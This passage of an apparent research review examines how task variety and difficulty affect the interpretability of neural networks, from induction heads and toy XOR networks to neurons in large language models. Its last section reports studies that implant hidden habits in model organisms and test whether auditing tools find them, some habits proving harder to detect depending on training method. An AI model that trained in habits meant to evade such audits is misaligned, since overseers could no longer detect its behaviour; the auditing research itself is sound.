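But the type of circuit does not determine whether a network can solve new tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that contained only the parts of a task-recognition head. With enough training tasks and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole 10 × 10 table, it too learned to predict new chains almost optimally. With few training tasks, it identified the training tasks instead, even when its task vector was large enough to hold the whole table.

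### Two thresholds

The two circuits grow at different speeds, and Gibson and colleagues found that this creates two thresholds:

| Number of training tasks | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises the tasks and never forms an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms first, and the memorising circuit later replaces it |
| More than about 7,000 | The induction head remains |

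The lower threshold comes from a race between two circuits, an induction head and one that memorises the tasks. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, while the memorising circuit takes longer with more tasks. Whichever first makes better predictions gets more influence over the output, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. Near 94 tasks, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head early or not at all.

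The researchers tested this explanation by changing how quickly each circuit developed. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the number of tasks needed for it to prevail over memorising. Speeding up memorising, by feeding the task's identity into the network, raised this threshold about tenfold. The first test is especially convincing because it changed neither the architecture nor the tasks.

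The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In the reduced network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of symbols had little effect. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in storing and retrieving the tables rather than in recognising the task.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 94. Researchers can't train a network forever to confirm that it never memorises, so they extrapolated from how long the induction head lasted. This time was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks. By this formula, an induction head lasts four times as long with 5,000 tasks as with 3,000. A second estimate, based on how many chains the networks had memorised, gave about 5,000 instead of 7,000.

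### Why general solutions fade

Raventós and colleagues had already seen general solutions appear and then fade. When the number of training tasks was below the threshold, their smaller networks first became more like ridge regression and later more like the memorising predictor. The order was reversed in modular addition, where networks memorised answers before they learned the rule. Both solutions to modular addition fitted the training data, and the rule needed smaller weights. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the general solution is also simpler, but the memorising one fits the training data better.

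Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade of fit against complexity into a formula. They treat a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with

log-odds of the memorising predictor = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training error is, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α depend on the setting. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and raised the file size to a fitted power. The memorising predictor needs its whole list of tasks, so ΔC grows with K.

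Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the general predictor. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor gradually outweighs its complexity. The two are equal when

N = [ΔC / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC would make the general solution last four times as long. More tasks also reduce ΔL, because a longer list leaves fewer gaps between tasks, which makes the two predictors more alike. The general solution should therefore last much longer with more tasks, and a training run of ordinary length may end before it fades.

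Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear functions, a classification task and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Using only three fitted constants per setting, it predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear functions. It also captured the effect of network size. Wider networks memorised more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

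This strongly supports the trade-off as a description of behaviour, but file size is only a proxy for how complex a predictor is for a transformer to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation. They also tested the mixture only on sequences from training tasks. The formula predicts outputs without using the network's weights, so it cannot show that the network contains two separate predictors.

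Cagnetta and Christensen avoid the need to measure complexity. They use a task much like the urns, in which each of K topics assigns a probability to each of V words, and a document is a random series of words from one topic. The general predictor is then a simple rule:

probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + V)

A loaded die works the same way, with V = 6. If three of the first four rolls are sixes, the rule gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 6) = 0.4 for another six.

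To learn such a rule from data, a network has to estimate about V² numbers, regardless of how many topics there are. To specialise, it has to estimate about K·V numbers, one for each word in each topic. With 32 words and 512 topics, the general rule requires 1,024 numbers and specialising requires 16,384. The network therefore learns the general rule first and specialises once the training data contain more than about K·V words, which in this example is only 128 documents of 128 words each. One-layer transformers matched both predictions closely, without any fitted constants.

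In this theory, the general solution always fades if the training data keep growing, unless something limits the network or its training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their threshold number of tasks, more data instead makes networks more general. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because, at least in the urn setting, their own networks slowly shifted towards memorising even with many tasks.

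In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) also found that the amount of data per task matters most. In their main experiments, 90% of sequences came from three major tasks and a varying number of minor tasks shared the rest, so adding minor tasks left less data for each. Networks then switched to the general solution, and making them up to 16 times wider only delayed the switch. When the researchers kept the data per minor task constant, the networks did not switch over the range the researchers could test.

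These results are easier to reconcile if the threshold depends on the amount of training and the network's capacity as well as on the tasks. For a given amount of training, more tasks favour the general solution. With more data per task, a network can memorise more tasks, until it runs out of capacity. The upper threshold found by Gibson and colleagues would be this capacity limit, but their tasks and network differ from those of Yan and colleagues, and neither group has tested the other's explanation in its own setting.

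### Which side is easier to interpret?

If variety made mechanisms more interpretable, the general solutions should be easier to understand than the memorising ones. The evidence is mixed.

Yan and colleagues found a very readable memorising mechanism in networks trained on three tasks. They used loaded dice, linear functions and Markov chains. In the middle layers, a network's activity was close to a sum of three parts: an overall average, a weighted average of three task vectors, and a part for the current token. The weights closely followed the ideal pᵢ. When they set these weights to random values, the predictions moved most of the way towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. A person can follow this description and use it to predict the output.

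Networks trained on many minor tasks had a second mechanism for new tasks, which used directions of activity almost at right angles to the task vectors. Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit from the examples in the prompt the network lost. A loss above 100% means the network did worse than if the examples had not helped at all.

| Setting | Directions removed | Loss on major tasks | Loss on new tasks |
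|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Second set | 4% | 96% |
| Linear functions | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Linear functions | Second set | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Second set | 2% | 100% |

The two mechanisms are therefore largely separate, and one network can contain both, so the question of whether such a network has memorised its tasks or learned the general rule has no single answer. Yan and colleagues could read some statistics of the prompt from the second set of directions, but they say they cannot explain how the network uses them to solve new tasks.

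For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues can explain much more of the general solution than of the memorising one. They reduced the induction head to a model with eight adjustable numbers, plus settings for how far back each layer looks, and it learned in the same abrupt way as the full network. The memorising circuit depends on a non-linear code for pairs of symbols and on a lookup that nobody has written out.

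For linear functions, researchers know which formula the outputs match but disagree about how transformers compute it. Goddard and colleagues cite some studies arguing that transformers use a form of gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps, and another arguing for a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. Raventós and colleagues point out that researchers have written down weights that would carry out gradient descent but have not yet shown that trained transformers use them.

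The number of tasks also affects how useful an explanation is. A weighted average of three task vectors is easy to picture, but with 5,000 tasks, the same description would need to list 5,000 vectors. The description of an induction head stays the same length however many tasks there are. More tasks may therefore favour mechanisms with shorter descriptions, if researchers can find them.

Yan and colleagues also tested a task for which no short summary of the prompt worked. They hid a balanced string of brackets, such as (()()), among random symbols. The number of brackets still open, a natural short summary, left 58–84% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, whereas the full series of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained. The network had apparently stored the whole series, so the task-vector account did not hold for this task.

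## Experiments that vary how hard the function is to compute

Researchers can also make a function harder to compute without making the data more varied. They have paired an easy feature with a hard one to test which a network relies on, and how it represents them when it has to learn both.

### Easy but less reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave small networks lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can detect, and the other half contained a hard feature that requires an XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% of the examples, which makes it useless, to 100%.

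After training, the researchers tested how much each network relied on one feature by making the other uninformative. When the easy feature barely predicted the label in the training data, the networks relied on the hard one, so they could learn it. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one.

An ideal predictor would do the opposite, because following the hard feature gives an error of 10% and following the easy one gives 20%. If the two features make their errors independently, they disagree in 26% of cases, and the hard feature is right in about 69% of those. However, each network had only 256 training examples, so it could probably memorise many of the exceptions to the easy feature, which would reduce the pressure to learn the hard one.

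Networks trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes similarly favoured some features over others. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, linear probes decoded colour from the trained network much better than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, the probes decoded shape better than texture. Probes on untrained networks ranked the features in the same order, so the random starting weights already indicated which feature would be easier to decode after training. In some layers, the other feature was harder to decode after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

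Easy features also led to more consistent representations. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which measures how much each network's activity differs between every pair of inputs, then correlates these differences across two networks. Networks trained to recognise shape had an average similarity of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for those trained on texture, the harder task. Untrained networks, at 0.619, were also more alike than those trained on texture.

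A harder function can offer more ways to compute it, although this seems to conflict with the claim that hard tasks leave fewer solutions. XOR, for example, has at least the two mechanisms described at the start of this report. The first gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, while the second does this for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each discards a distinction the other keeps, so no formula can fully convert one representation into the other. Harder tasks did make the dynamics of Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks more alike, but those tasks were often just more copies of one task, each as simple as the original.

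### Learned equally well, represented unequally

The networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* had to learn both an easy feature and a hard one, because each feature had its own output. In the main experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. After training, the networks gave the right answer for both features on all the test data.

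The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained. This method predicts the activity of the units from the value of the feature, which is the reverse of a linear probe. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

Variance grows with the square of distance, so a tenfold difference in variance means that changing the easy feature moves the activity about three times as far as changing the hard one. A probe can still read both features perfectly if there is little noise.

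The network also used both features. For each feature, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without it, then added a multiple of this difference to the network's activity or subtracted it. They could flip the network's answer for either feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, which may also mean that small disturbances affect that answer more.

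Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn the easy feature first, and when the researchers trained them on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It remained because a network can represent a hard feature through various intermediate steps that explain some of the activity. The researchers therefore also measured how much variance all 16 possible combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together. With this measure, the gap disappeared only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

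The easy feature's variance in the representation also kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were improving quickly on the hard feature. A feature's variance is therefore a poor guide to how well the network has learned it.

### What methods miss when they look for large directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a network's activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two directions. For these networks, the plot shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. Someone who saw just this plot might think the network computes only the easy feature.

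Another test restricted the network itself to its largest components. With two, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until it kept at least four. Training on additional easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness. These are separate networks that researchers train to rebuild a model's activity from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than single units. Their training penalises squared reconstruction error, so leaving out a feature with a tenth of another's variance adds about a tenth as much to that penalty. This is a prediction, because the 2024 experiments did not test sparse autoencoders.

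Comparisons between networks can also be misleading. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one. In a later comparison that Lampinen and colleagues describe, networks trained on the same set of hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The comparison mostly failed to show that all the hard-feature networks had learned the same functions.

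A study could therefore find that networks trained on hard tasks are less interpretable simply because its methods tend to miss the hard features. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for prominent patterns. In the small networks, researchers could correct for this bias only because they already knew every relevant feature.

Difficulty is also not the only influence on variance, and its effect sometimes reverses:

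- Features that were present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.
- Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. This depended on the training algorithm.
- Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but a version with connections that skip layers favoured shape, although it also learned colour first.
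- In transformers that read nested brackets, the simplest feature dominated near the output, while the depth of nesting dominated an earlier part of the network.

These experiments used small networks and artificial data. The high-variance features were also real parts of the mechanism, so an analysis that finds only them is incomplete rather than wrong.

### Damaging the weights

Replacing weights with their signs was one of five ways in which Jankowski and colleagues damaged trained networks, all without retraining:

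| Perturbation | Change to the weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Remove the smallest weights | Networks for the hard pair lost accuracy much sooner |
| Binarisation | Replace each weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign | Networks for the easy pair still worked; those for the hard pair dropped to chance |
| Noise | Add a random number to each weight | Networks for the hard pair were more sensitive |
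| Sign flipping | Reverse the signs of the smallest weights | A moderate amount improved binarised networks |
| Shuffling | Exchange weights between connections | Networks for the easy pair hardly changed if each connection kept its sign |

Binarisation reduced accuracy by almost 50 percentage points for networks that distinguish handwritten 7s from 9s, but hardly at all for those that distinguish 0s from 3s. Half-learned solutions cannot explain these differences, because the networks for every pair of digits had a test accuracy above 98% beforehand. Shuffling the weights while keeping their signs produced nearly the same ranking of digit pairs. Networks trained on pictures of clothing showed similar patterns.

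The other tests show that much of the damage to networks for hard pairs came from enlarging unimportant weights, not just from losing fine detail. Binarisation turns a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1 into the same number, so connections that contributed almost nothing now count as much as important ones. When the researchers removed the smallest weights before binarising, the networks for the hard pair recovered abruptly. At some levels of pruning, they even did better than equally pruned networks that kept their exact weights. Adding moderate noise before binarisation also helped, probably because it made the signs of the small weights more random, so their contributions tended to cancel out.

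The two small XOR networks are both easy to understand, but only the first is fragile, which shows why fragility is weak evidence about readability. The first computes y = h1 − 2·h2, and binarisation changes only the −2, to −1. The network then outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so it computes OR. The second, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), contains only weights of +1 and −1, so binarisation changes nothing.

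Conversely, a robust network can be hard to read. If we add the thousand paired units from the start of this report to the second XOR network, it still works after binarisation because each pair still cancels, but it is no easier to read.

Jankowski and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring how much there is to explain. They simplified each layer's table of weights by keeping only its strongest directions. Two directions were enough for the easy pair of digits, but the hard pair needed more. A person would so have more parts to describe for the hard pair, though the test does not show whether any single part is harder to understand.

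The researchers also applied the perturbations to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to find names in text. Binarising an early layer badly damaged its performance, but binarising the deeper layers they tested caused no loss. These layers all belong to one network trained on one task, so fragility depends on a layer's position as well as on the task.

### Layers that mirror layered rules

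A hard function may be easier to understand if it consists of simple steps and the network follows them. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks in which layers of random rules turn a class label into a string of symbols.

In a small example with two levels, class 1 can be written as "d e". Then d can become "g h" or "i g", and e can become "h h" or "g i". The string "g h h h" belongs to class 1 because "g h" stands for d, "h h" for e, and "d e" for class 1. Since "g h" and "i g" both stand for d, they are synonyms, and exchanging them never changes the class. No pair of symbols can stand for two different things.

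A network could solve the task by memorising strings, or by working backwards through the rules, one level at a time. With n_c classes, m synonyms for each symbol or class, and L levels of rules, deep networks needed about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

training examples to learn the task. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error was below a tenth of the error from guessing. The table shows what this formula gives for eight classes, eight synonyms and rules that replace each symbol with two others:

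| Levels of rules | Symbols in each string | Possible strings | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 · 8³ = 4,096 | 8 · 8² = 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 · 8⁷ = 16,777,216 | 8 · 8³ = 4,096 |

With two levels, a network needs about an eighth of all possible strings as examples. With three levels, it needs eight times as many examples, but these are only about 0.02% of the possible strings.

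The formula matches the point at which synonyms become recognisable by counting. Because "g h" and "i g" both stand for d, they appear equally often in each class, whereas pairs with different meanings usually do not. With v symbols per level, the relative size of these real differences and of the random error in the counts from P examples are roughly

real differences ≈ √( m·v / m^L )

random error ≈ √( n_c·m·v / P )

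The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L. Each extra level shrinks the real differences by a factor of √m, so a network needs m times as many examples to detect them.

The researchers tested whether the networks used synonyms by swapping them in the input and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. With enough data, the second layer became almost insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third layer to swaps one level up, and so on, so the networks' layers matched the layers of rules. This insensitivity appeared at the same amount of data at which the test error fell.

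This is good evidence that networks can recover a layered generating process, but not that harder functions encourage them to do so. In the case described above, 1,000 training examples are enough to learn two levels of rules but not three. The networks were large enough to fit their training data perfectly in either case, so with three levels they would mostly memorise it. When the function was harder, the networks needed more data to learn the rules.

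Depth was also necessary. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. Deep networks had the same problem when trained in a regime where their internal features hardly changed.

Even deep networks that matched the structure of the rules could fail. In another version of the task, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every pair of symbols appeared equally often in every class. The rules were still layered, but counting pairs no longer revealed any synonyms. The networks' test error stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. XOR with many inputs is a special case of this task. Training can therefore fail to find a rule that a person could write down in a few lines, if the rule is too hard to learn from its parts.

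The researchers could interpret the successful networks partly because they already knew the rules, and so knew which synonyms to exchange in their tests. If the rules were unknown, they would first have to discover which inputs count as synonyms. Real images and language also contain ambiguity and uneven frequencies, which this version of the model leaves out.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

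Networks can be hard to explain even when they are tiny and their task is simple. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has published a collection of such networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The group that ARC studied longest reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest:

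| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC requires an explanation to let someone calculate the network's accuracy from the structure of its weights, without running the network on many examples and counting the errors. One way to judge such a calculation is to check whether it is at least as precise as random testing with the same amount of computing. Knowing an algorithm that would solve the task is not enough, because that does not explain how often the network gets it wrong.

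The smallest network in the table meets this standard. With two numbers, a and b, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the network by hand. Its two units compute ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), the same expressions as in the second XOR network, so whichever unit is active shows which number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but two weightings that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples to reach the same precision.

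ARC could explain only some of the units in the network with 432 weights. One roughly stores the largest of the earlier numbers, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more units contribute to "leave-one-out" maximums, the largest values that remain when one number is ignored. For the list 3, 9, 5, ignoring each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 5 and 9. Only ignoring the largest number lowers the maximum, which becomes the second largest number, 5.

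This idea is clear enough that ARC used it to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and an accuracy of 99%. But 11 of the trained network's 16 units are still unexplained and have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, and most of these 11 have many strong connections. The approximations used for the other five also become less accurate as the units get more complex. ARC challenged researchers to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does, and said that success on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

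Few of the explanations described so far would meet ARC's standard. A less complete explanation can still be useful, for example if it lets researchers correctly predict the effect of changing one feature. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that a network that learns a short rule will have a short description. A person can find the second largest of ten numbers in seconds, and ARC could write down a good method for a network to do it, but ARC could not fully explain the network that training produced.

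In the table, the networks trained on longer lists are also larger and less accurate, so comparing them does not show how much of this problem comes from the task's difficulty. Training networks with 16 hidden units to the same accuracy on lists of three, five and ten numbers would help to separate these causes.

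## Evidence from large vision and language models

Around 2017, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that simple models are easy to understand, somewhat better ones are confusing, and still better ones become easier again because they start to use concepts that people also use. The confusing middle stage became known as the "valley of confused abstractions". This pattern offers some hope of understanding networks with billions of weights, even though ARC could not fully explain one with 432.

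### The valley of confused abstractions

Olah gave examples in reply to an online post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* All of them are image classifiers:

| Network | Training images | Olah's impression |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | Handwritten digits | Easy to understand |
| One hidden layer | Handwritten digits | Very hard |
| Large convolutional networks | Handwritten digits or tiny photographs | Perhaps slightly easier |
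| AlexNet | ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 categories | Noticeably easier, with quite a few readable units |
| InceptionV1 | ImageNet | Easier still |

Olah described these as impressions rather than systematic measurements, and asked people not to take the original graph too seriously.

The first two networks learned from the same images, so the hidden layer must account for the difference between them. Between these networks and AlexNet, network size, image variety and the number of categories all increased. Each of these changes could have made the networks easier to understand, so the examples can't show which one did. In the last step, size fell from about 60 million weights in AlexNet to about 7 million in InceptionV1.

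To separate these causes, researchers would need to train networks of several sizes, each on both digits and photographs. They would also need to train some networks to sort the same photographs into ten broad categories instead of 1,000, which changes the task but not the variety of the images.

Olah listed several possible explanations for the pattern:

- Weak networks cannot express the right concepts, so they use a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the right answer.
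- Networks overfit small datasets and learn special cases. ImageNet is harder to overfit, so this explanation resembles the diversity hypothesis.
- Networks store several unrelated features in the same units, which is called superposition, and the stronger networks may do this less.
- Overfitting may itself cause superposition, because special cases are rarely active and therefore easy to pack together.
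- The pattern may be peculiar to vision, or to the networks Olah happened to study.

Olah suspected a mix of these causes, which have different implications for task difficulty. If weak networks are confusing because they can't express the right concepts, a harder task should make a network of fixed size less readable. If overfitting is the cause, a harder and more varied dataset should make it more readable.

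Neel Nanda doubted that language models follow the curve at all, because transformers with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. One reply suggested that text and numbers come in discrete symbols, which suit tidy algorithms, whereas an image network needs many of its weights to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Another reply pointed out that the answer depends on whether we count a model's readable abilities or measure their share of what it does. A tiny transformer may be almost fully readable but do very little, while a larger one could have more readable abilities in total even though they make up a smaller share.

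### A test with human subjects

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured the interpretability of individual units experimentally. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that hardly activated it, then decided which of two new images activated the unit more. A unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%.

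The researchers tested nine networks and chose 84 units at random from each. Thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 participants. The smallest network was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the largest had 89 million weights. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Scores were slightly lower for the two newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. When the examples were artificial images designed to activate a unit, people's scores fell as the networks' accuracy rose.

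This experiment starts roughly where Olah's examples end. It suggests that the improvement did not continue beyond InceptionV1, but it included no smaller networks, so it can't test whether there was a valley before that.

A score of 80% also overstates how interpretable the units are, because the two new images were usually the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, scores dropped sharply. People could recognise what a unit responded to most strongly, but had a poor idea of how it responded to images between the two extremes.

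The study varied the networks' scale and design but not their task, since all nine could classify ImageNet photographs. The closest it came to varying the task was including two networks that had first learned from 400 million captioned images. Their training differed from the others' in both data and objective, yet neither was clearly easier to interpret. This seems to be evidence against the idea that more varied data help. However, the CoinRun ratings stopped rising after 30,000 levels, and a million photographs may already be past the equivalent point, where more variety no longer helps.

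### Networks trained on different tasks

An older study did compare tasks. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues checked automatically whether single units in image networks correspond to concepts that people have named. They used a collection of images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas of each image where it was most active and compared them with the outlines:

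score = (area in both) / (area in either)

If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 150, and they overlap on 50, the combined area is 200 pixels and the unit's score for "dog" is 50/200, or 0.25. The researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score across all images was above 0.04, a lenient standard.

Among networks with the AlexNet design but different training, one trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, had detectors for more distinct concepts than one trained on ImageNet's objects. Both had detectors for more concepts than networks trained without human labels, for example by reassembling shuffled pictures. Those networks developed many detectors for textures but few for objects.

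The scene network had only about 200 categories to tell apart, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet, so the number of categories does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that scenes consist of objects. A stove and a sink are good evidence of a kitchen, so a network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from detecting both. Reordering the pieces of a picture can be very difficult, but matching edges and textures helps a lot. The content of a task may therefore affect how readable the units are more than its difficulty does.

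The scene network had also learned from different photographs, and more of them, so even this comparison did not isolate the effect of the task. The method favours networks whose concepts are on the list, because a unit with a clear meaning would count as unreadable if nobody had outlined its concept.

### Single neurons are more readable than they seemed

Early studies such as *Network Dissection* encouraged researchers to interpret networks one neuron at a time. Many gave up on this after finding neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the standard explanation, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features.

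In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who had helped to discover the supposed mixtures, argues that interpreting them as mixtures was largely a mistake. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a new reading of the cat and car neuron as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

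Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 network were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the task, the training data and the size of the network the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Task difficulty therefore cannot explain why the original layer was hard to interpret.

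Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, and found all of them broadly readable. Small versions had neurons for coarse concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Because only size varied, this comparison provides one part of the experiment that Olah's examples lacked. It showed no valley, but the essay is informal and relies on Cammarata's own judgement.

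The essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves, because the two can have different meanings. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

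The 2023 figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL, so comparing it with the newer figure doesn't establish that larger, better-trained models are far more readable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning. The model did not change between 2023 and 2026, so that whole increase came from better tools and different criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. The remaining gap between 70% and 90% could reflect differences in the two models' size, training data or architecture, or the fact that one figure counts whole neurons and the other counts halves.

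Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of the examples still look like mixtures to him. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single meaning.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of these judgements with tests. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

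Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's error by only 2.9%. This makes it more reasonable to describe a neuron by its strongest responses, although they conclude that some neurons are genuine mixtures.

A neuron that looks like a mixture of concepts when judged by what activates it can still have a single effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both contexts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

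Changing a single neuron is rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong, because facts are usually spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a computation can be described as briefly in terms of neurons as in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

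Interpretable neurons do not guarantee an interpretable mechanism. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries nobody can be sure a description of a neuron is complete. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

### The same behaviour, more or less visible

Studies of existing models can't hold behaviour constant, but researchers can train a known behaviour into a model, called a model organism, and test whether interpretability tools reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two language models with about a billion weights each. They used three harmless behaviours: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the topic is food, and mentioning submarines when the topic is military.

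The researchers taught each habit in seven ways. Three basic methods trained the model on example conversations, on documents that mention the habit indirectly, or on pairs of answers where it learns to prefer one. Each method was used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method added the habit to the preference data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident. They also trained 96 "students", which learned a habit only from the answers of a model that already had it.

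They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. They then applied four interpretability tools. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The table shows how often an investigator that did not know the habit could identify it with the oracle's help, from prompts unrelated to the habit:

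| How the model learned the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Preference pairs within the original training data | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Some training methods made the behaviour much harder to find than others, even though it was the same behaviour and equally strong. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers retrained the cake models with their data in a different order. However, new training data for the submarine habit did make that habit harder to find.

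Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This is a weak test of whether variety helps, because adding text about other subjects does not rule out any shortcut for the habit.

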